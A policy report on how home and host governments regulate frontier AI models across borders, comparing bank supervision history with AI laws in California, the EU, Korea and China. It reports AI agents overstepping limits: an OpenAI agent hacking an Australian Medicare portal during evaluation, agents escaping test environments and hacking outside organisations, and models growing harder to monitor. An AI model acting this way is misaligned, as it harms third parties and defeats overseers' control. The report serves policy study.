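# Home and host regulation of frontier AI models used across borders

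## Why one AI model answers to several governments

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to train one, and most of these companies are in the United States or China, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). People use these models almost everywhere. A government whose citizens and agencies rely on one wants to know what it can do, how its maker tested it and what has gone wrong with it, but the maker is usually in another country.

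A company in California might train a model and sell online access to it to customers in the European Union, South Korea and Australia. Customers send requests to the company's servers and receive answers, so no copy of the model needs to leave the United States. The company is the developer (called a "provider" in EU law). The United States is the home country, where the developer has its base and whose government can reach it most directly. The EU, Korea and Australia are host countries, where people use the model but the developer has no base. The EU counts as a single host. France has a maker of general-purpose models, Mistral AI, but Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier based on published estimates of training compute as of July 2026.

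Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like to use it as a threshold because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model first by the breadth of its abilities, and adds a separate tier of duties for models that carry "systemic risk".

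Compute measures an input to training, so developers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. These are structured tests of whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. A developer's safety framework is its written rules for running such tests, judging severe risks and deciding on safeguards. A model report sets out one model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. An incident report is a notice to a government that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

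### What the home country can do and the host cannot

Because the developer is on its territory, a home government can send inspectors to its offices, compel its staff to answer questions, read its test logs and order it to hold a model back before anyone outside the company has used it, if the legislature grants these powers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for granting them. It defines supervision as regulation in which officials have powers to gather information and wide discretion in using those powers. The article would reserve supervision for fields where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, and it counts frontier AI among them. A host government may accept this argument but have no developer on its territory to supervise.

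The host is still exposed, because a model's capabilities take shape in training and pass into every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children: the developer's choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether the model can produce such material, which can then appear in any country the model reaches. They describe a state in this position as governing models made "by companies it cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the limit on licensing, since a host can refuse a product entry to its market even if it has no authority over the developer. But refusal comes after the developer has made its main decisions.

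### Lacking information, lacking authority, learning too late

Australia experienced this in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. It reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient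 records.

The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Three separate problems caused these delays, and they need different remedies.

Australia lacked information about the breach because OpenAI held the record of what the agent had done and nobody in Canberra was looking for it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Even a regulator with the power to impose enormous fines would have lacked this information.

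The Australian government also lacked authority over OpenAI. When the inquiry sat in October, the government was still only considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon telling the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own "voluntary actions". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and that Kwon flew in from the United States to apologise in his place. A government can also have information and still lack authority, since many of the government bodies that test AI models have no power to act on what they find.

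Australia also learned too late. OpenAI had described the flaw and offered supporting evidence by September, but the agency's staff confirmed only on 15 September that the vulnerability was real, which suggests that it had been open to other intruders for nearly three months after the breach. Australia caused some of the delay itself. Services Australia's security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it arrived. A strict deadline for developers would not have shortened those nine days. OpenAI became faster without any new law. KBC reports that it notified the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours, after it had begun monitoring its training runs in real time. Because this practice is voluntary, however, the company can drop it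 as easily as it adopted it.

The case fits badly with the picture of a product crossing a border, because the model was unreleased and the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating it. Strictly speaking, Australia was not yet a host country for that model. The breach was also not an isolated event. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, one of the national institutes that governments have set up to test advanced models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its evaluation runs. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would not cover any of these incidents.

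### How bank supervisors divided the work

The terms "home" and "host" come from banking, where supervisors met a similar problem half a century ago. GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts 131 foreign branches of American banks in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980. Supervisors in the home country could not easily see what these branches were doing. Supervisors in the host country could see the branches but had no direct authority over the parent banks on which the branches' health depended. The auditors also describe a fear of "competition in laxity", in which banks move towards the weakest rules and other countries loosen theirs to keep up.

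The failure of a West German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, in 1974 forced regulators to address gaps in cross-border bank supervision. By the Basel Committee's own account, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set the committee up at the end of that year, and closing those gaps was one of its first aims. This led to the committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), soon known as the Concordat, which its members did not publish until 1981.

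The Concordat's basic principle was that no foreign banking office should escape supervision. The agreement divided supervision according to the office's legal form and the kind of risk. A branch is legally part of its parent bank, so its solvency (whether it is viable in the long run) is the parent's solvency, and the home authority took the lead. Liquidity, the ability to pay obligations as they fall due, depends heavily on local markets and practices, so the host took the lead there. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host's own law, so the host had the larger role from the start.

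| Type of foreign office | Who leads on solvency, 1975 | Who leads on solvency, 1983 | Who leads on liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home | Home | Host |
| Subsidiary | Host | Home and host jointly | Host |
| Joint venture | Host | Usually the country of incorporation | Host (country of incorporation) |

The changes of 1983 followed the collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano in 1982. Neither Italy nor Luxembourg took responsibility for the bank's Luxembourg subsidiary, partly because it was legally a holding company, not a bank. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983) therefore asked home authorities to examine a bank's entire worldwide business, which supervisors call consolidated supervision. It also told home and host authorities to judge whether the other was doing its job. A host that found the home country's supervision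 inadequate could forbid the bank to operate or set conditions on its operations.

Information still moved slowly. The Basel Committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990) explains why. Host authorities were short of staff and unsure what the home authority would find useful, while home authorities saw little need to ask about a small office that was causing no trouble. The supplement recommended that host authorities report material problems to the home authority without being asked. It asked less of home authorities. They should answer factual questions from hosts, but the committee accepted that they would sometimes withhold damaging news about a parent bank. The supplement also urged countries to relax secrecy laws that prevented this sharing, provided that the recipient kept the information confidential and used it only for supervision.

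The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) then failed, and the IMF's *Managing Risks to the International Banking System* (1996) treats that failure as the main reason for strengthening the Concordat. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups and Their Cross-Border Establishments* (1992) turned some of the earlier advice into standards that the members "expect each other to observe", including a rule that both the home and host authorities must consent before a bank opens an office abroad. These standards came seventeen years after the first guidelines, and the committee still had no power to change any member's law.

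### Where the comparison with banks fails

A foreign bank's branch is physically in the host country, with staff the host can question and books it can inspect. Some hosts also required foreign branches to keep a minimum amount of capital in the country. A model that runs on servers abroad may have no local employees or money behind it. If so, the host has nobody to summon and nothing to seize, and can regulate only the sale of the product.

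The division of labour between home and host supervisors in banking is also hard to copy for AI. Host supervisors took on liquidity, which they could oversee better than anyone else. A host country can usefully test a model in its own language and watch how its own people use it. But because the model is the same everywhere, so are its dangerous capabilities, and no part of them naturally falls to the local authority.

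Information also has to flow from home to host authorities. The 1990 supplement assumes that the host "is often in the best position to detect problems", because the bank's foreign office is on its soil, and the 1992 standards mainly protect the home authority's right to gather data from abroad. With AI, the developer and its home government are likely to know about problems first, as OpenAI did. Host countries therefore need the part of the banking system that was always weaker, the advice that home authorities "should be ready to take host authorities into their confidence".

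The largest difference from banking may be in the home country. Everything in the later banking texts presupposes a home authority that can supervise the whole firm. Under the 1992 standards, if there is no such authority, the host should either keep the bank out or admit it under restrictions and supervise the local offices itself. The second option makes sense for an office in the host's capital, but not for a model on foreign servers that the host cannot reach.

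### Four responses

Host governments have four main ways to narrow these gaps. Under mirror filing, the developer gives the host regulator the same safety document or incident report it files at home, at the same time or soon after. Under recognition, the host accepts compliance or an evaluation in another country in place of its own requirement. In joint testing, the national AI institutes of several countries evaluate a model together. Under an access condition, a developer may offer a model in the country only if the developer meets stated duties, such as reporting.

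None of these approaches works well alone. Mirror filing gives a host copies of what developers file at home, so it helps little if the home country requires little of them. Recognition requires the host to judge how good the foreign evaluation is. Bank supervisors found similar judgements difficult, and told the GAO that an agency could look strong on its organisation chart but be ineffective in practice. A host can learn how good a foreign evaluator is by taking part in a joint test, but this needs a developer willing to hand over its model. An access condition can put pressure on a developer that is no longer willing. A host that imposes conditions will usually gain little from them unless it has experts to read what developers submit.

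Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 combines several of these elements. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. Because the duties would fall on the company, they could extend to an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Whether they do will depend on the drafting, since the announcement included no bill, starting date or threshold for which companies or models the plan would cover.

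## What governments require developers to test and report

Australia's November announcement did not specify which models its rules would cover or what developers would have to provide. California, the EU, Korea and several other governments have already settled both points in law. Most of their laws require a developer to document how it manages severe risks and to provide some information about each new model, but very few require it to test the model. The laws differ on how powerful a model must be to be covered, which risks they address and who may read the full documents.

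### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, and federal testing before release is voluntary, so the binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the testing organisation METR's guide for laboratory staff.

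SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside evaluators and protects its models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The law doesn't require any particular test, so the developer chooses its own methods, but it can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its published commitments. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep its commitments few and vague, since those are harder to break.

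California's nearest equivalent to a model report is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In its report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also review its framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

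A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries go only to the state, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

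The hardest question for American legislators has been whether to require outside checks of a developer's work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reports that legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's first draft also included it, but fierce opposition led legislators to remove it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, approved in 2026, which requires outside audits from 2028. An audit can be narrower than an evaluation, however, because an auditor may check that a company followed its own framework without running any new tests on the model.

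### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the lower of the Act's two tiers of duties, applies to nearly all general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. Article 53 does not specify which tests to run. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build products on the model.

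Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the law presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

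The Act covers these duties in only a few lines, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has declined. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework or any update.

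The framework has to name "trigger points", the Code's term for moments in a model's life at which the signatory runs extra, lighter tests. A company might set one at a certain amount of training compute, for example, or when it first gives outside users access. *Global AI Governance Overview* instead takes trigger points to be the compute thresholds at which legal duties begin.

In a model report under the Code, the signatory explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, documents how it identified, tested and reduced the systemic risks, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its case for releasing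 the model no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Signatories publish only summaries, and only so far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code is also the most specific of these documents about the conditions for good testing. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days with the model before release. Where security permits, they should also be able to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to test a version with most of its safeguards removed. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfill them, and a clever user may get around the refusal. Signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than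 one already assessed.

A company that does not sign the Code need not follow these details, but it must still satisfy Article 55 by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Schwab and colleagues add that signing the Code does not prove compliance. Only an official European standard can create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

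### Korea and China

Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties in Article 32 apply to systems that meet three conditions, which Schwab and colleagues describe as training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations, a test of whether the technology is state of the art, and a test of how severe the risk is. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that an earlier draft combined the same compute figure with criteria that the science minister would publish. This would have let the ministry narrow the range of systems covered without new legislation.

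A company in this class must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, according to the summary of the official translation in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to an analysis of the Act by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. Korea does not require the company to get permission first, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that it may deploy a covered system as long as it meets the duties.

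China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have no compute threshold. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally, however powerful the model is.

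China's tests are unusually concrete. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, companies were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Because this method measures the answers a service gives its users, it would reveal little about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

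The table sets out the duties that apply up to and during release.

| Regime | Models covered | Testing required | Main document | Who receives it | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Developer's own methods | Safety framework; transparency report | Public, with redactions; internal-use summaries go to the state | Framework yearly; new report for each new or substantially modified model |
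| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own methods, described in more detail | Safety framework | Public | Framework yearly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Developer's own methods; outside audits from 2028 | Safety framework | Public | Regular |
| EU, Article 53 | General-purpose models | None prescribed; developer records its tests | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Kept up to date |
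| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Under the Code, safety framework and model report | AI Office, unredacted; some summaries public | Framework yearly; report at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Korea, Article 32 | 10²⁶ operations, plus tests of technology and severity | Risk assessment; no named test | Results of the risk measures | Minister of Science and ICT | Duty lasts for the system's life |
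| China, Interim Measures | Public services that can shape opinion; no compute threshold | Security assessment of outputs | Filing | Cyberspace Administration of China; list of filed services public | Within 10 working days of a change |

For a host country, the fourth and fifth columns matter most. Its officials can read a Californian transparency report the day it appears, without a treaty or the developer's help. But the developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and they only summarise its risk findings. The EU's signatories send fuller documents to the AI Office, but other host countries have no right to see them.

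### A model between two thresholds

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 500 billion weights on about 16.7 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. A common rule of thumb puts the compute at six operations for each weight and each token:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations is at five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. EU law presumes that such a model carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the threshold. It may argue under Article 52 that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, all the duties in Article 55 apply, and a company that has signed the Code must also send the AI Office a model report.

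In California, the same model is not a frontier model. If the company has never begun training a larger one, SB 53 does not require it to produce a framework, a transparency report or summaries for the state. If the company has a larger model, it may already have published a framework, but the law does not require that framework to cover the smaller model. Korea would also exclude the model because it does not meet the first of the three conditions. In China, the amount of compute would not affect the developer's obligations.

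The company might therefore have to give the EU a detailed account of a model that it doesn't have to report on to its home state. A third country that asked the company only for copies of its home-state filings would receive no document on this model, even though the EU considers it potentially dangerous.

The gap can close during a model's life. California counts compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so another 5 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the model up to the Californian threshold. The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. In California, crossing it is conclusive, while in Korea it is necessary but not sufficient.

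California and the EU also treat revenue differently. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million a year is exempt from most of California's heavier duties. The EU's threshold does not depend on revenue, so the start-up would have to meet all of Article 55's requirements if it offered the model there.

### Which test results count

The laws cover different dangers, even for a model that is above every threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act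 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The EU defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) as risk that arises from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale through products built on the model, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The Code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: offensive cyber capability, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

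Some test results would give a developer evidence of both a systemic risk and a catastrophic risk, as those terms are defined. For example, a test might show that volunteers with no training in biology got much further towards making a dangerous pathogen with the model's help than without it.

If the developer runs a persuasion trial and finds that the model can change the political views of large numbers of people by deceiving them, that finding is direct evidence of harmful manipulation under the Code. It does not fit any of California's routes to catastrophe, and such manipulation could happen without anyone dying or losing property.

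Cyber test results can also fall under one set of rules but not the other. Testers might find that a criminal who directs every step can break into hospital networks much faster with the model's help. The Code's category of cyber offence covers this, but California's covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If the model could run the whole attack alone, the result would meet California's requirement on cause, but it would still not meet the requirement on size if the likely outcome were a day of cancelled appointments and $200 million in damage. The EU could treat a serious disruption of critical infrastructure as a systemic risk at a much lower level of loss.

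CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. This is right for models on the market, but California goes further on models used inside the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the risk that an in-house model will learn to evade its monitoring, and to send the state a summary, even if the developer never intends to release the model. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act would probably not apply to such a model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an unreleased model of roughly this kind.

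California names autonomous theft and extortion, which are not among the four systemic risks the Code lists. But signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond that list, and they would find it hard to leave out large-scale theft by a model.

A developer could therefore run one set of tests but have to give two governments different reports on the results. A host government that received only the Californian report might learn nothing about the persuasion trial.

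### How few evaluation duties bind anyone

The regimes in the table are unusual. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a survey of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, France, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Peru and Taiwan, and excludes the United States and China. The researchers chose it for regional spread, for economic and diplomatic weight and partly for the languages they could read, so its percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

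Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. They divided each document into provisions, usually one per section, and sorted these into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

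AI models proposed the coding for most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. No one on the team read Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew well, so the team relied on machine translation with further checks for documents in those languages.

The search found 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Of the provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85 binding provisions, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

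Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions on model evaluation, but only six are in binding law. Ninety of the 136 include self-assessment, and only 30 allow for an independent third party. Most of the documents that name a test don't specify the benchmark or the result that would count as failure. Only two provisions in the sample mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do and is the most directly relevant to the danger of weapons.

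Governments have found it easier to set up testing bodies than to require developers to use them. The UK, Japan and Canada test models themselves, with the developers' agreement. Singapore and India publish testing methods and leave companies to apply them. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on authorities that already have power over companies for other reasons, such as government buyers or central banks. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put binding evaluation duties on developers, but none has passed.

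Counting legal texts can understate the pressure on companies. The sample includes no binding Japanese law, but an expert interviewed for the study said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance may influence a supplier to the Japanese government, but is less likely to influence a foreign developer that sells nothing to it.

### What Korea's Article 30 requires

Schwab and colleagues state in their survey's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Their chapter on evaluation appears to contradict this, because it lists two binding provisions that reach "the entity that built the model": Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

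The text of the Korean law supports the abstract. In the official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation to ensure". Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* similarly summarises Article 30 as a power by which the minister "may support" organisations that seek certification voluntarily.

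The third paragraph of Article 30 does apply to developers. It requires a company to try to obtain verification before offering high-impact AI. This is much weaker than a duty to run a test, because a company could fail to obtain verification and still release its system. High-impact AI is also defined by use, so a frontier model does not fall into the category merely because it is powerful. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists fields such as energy supply, medical devices and loan decisions.

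The contradiction probably arises because Schwab and colleagues record a document's legal force separately from the strength of the language in each provision. Article 30 belongs to a binding statute, so it counts among the six binding provisions on evaluation even though its wording does not require a test. For the same reason, the 22 percent figure measures how much of the material is in binding law, and the share that requires anyone to do something specific is probably smaller.

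Korea still places a firm duty on developers through Article 32, which Schwab and colleagues classify under risk assessment. Developers can hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it, but the Act sets no standard for the tests, so they may choose their own. If the minister suspects a violation, Article 40 allows officials to demand data from the company or investigate it. Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample that have put binding duties of this kind on developers.

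## How a host country ties market access to reporting

A host country can enforce duties on a developer abroad only by tying them to something it controls, usually access to its market. The law applies the duties to any company that does a specified thing, such as offering the model to local customers. Officials also need a contact in the country, powers to demand documents and test the model, and a penalty for companies that refuse. The EU AI Act contains all of these, in provisions spread between Article 2 and Article 101.

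### Entering the EU market

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this rule. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business. A free download counts, and so does paid access, even when the model runs on a server in California.

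A developer that offers its model in the EU only through its own chatbot still meets the trigger, because it has placed the model on the market along with the chatbot, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission exempts models that a company uses only in inessential internal processes that do not affect people's rights, but not models with systemic risk.

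Article 52 can require a company to notify the European Commission about a powerful model before any sale, because a company planning a large training run may know in advance that the model will meet the compute threshold. The Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. If a company does not do so and the Commission learns of the model another way, it can designate the model as carrying systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. But the Commission must first learn of the model, and nobody outside the company measures how much compute a training run used.

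Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information to the AI Office and cooperates with it, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

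The representative can be a firm outside the developer's business. Andreas Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that his firm, Prighter, represents model providers. Such a firm can store documents and pass on letters, but it has no control over the model. Fines under Article 101 fall on the provider, so the representative gives the EU an address and a set of files but no assets to seize.

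### Documents, tests and withdrawal

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the Commission's requests for information to state their legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 already require, along with anything else it needs to judge compliance. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

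If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests, or through other technical means, including source code.

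This power suits a host country because officials in Brussels can query a model in California without sending anyone there. But an ordinary API usually gives access to the model with its safeguards on, and officials depend on the developer for deeper access. They also have no stated power to enter a developer's offices to investigate a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model.

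Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request risk-reducing measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 93*, its power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which holds the main safety duties. To make a provider improve poor safety work, the Commission would therefore have to run its own evaluation, restrict the model or rely on the threat of a fine. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these binding.

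The Act calls all of these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the ceiling as 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is:

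0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

A fine of €600 million equals about eleven days of this developer's sales. Because the calculation uses past sales, the burden is lighter for a company that is growing fast. If this developer's sales rose to €50 billion in the year of the decision, €600 million would be 1.2 percent of them. The €15 million figure sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15 percent of it, a much larger share than a large developer could lose.

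### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For the year before that, the duties applied but the AI Office could only hold informal talks with developers about compliance. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

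The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets, one covering model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, though Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

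This second group is a useful test of the EU's reach because its members had kept their distance from the regulator. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and that Chinese companies were among those it had asked. Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security, so they may not all come from this group. If they do, formal letters got answers that informal talks had not.

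Articles 91 and 101 support treating the letters as binding, but the AI Office's heading, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt. Mondaq explains that, for the AI systems the Office supervises, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91, which governs models, has no voluntary version. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and failure to do so is a ground for a fine under Article 101.

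In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission went on to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

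In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, restriction on a model or fine under Article 101.

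The Future Society and other campaign groups want the EU to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask for evaluations, market removal and fines where its information requests reveal breaches. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. This would take more people than the AI Office has. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

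### Korea's representative and China's block

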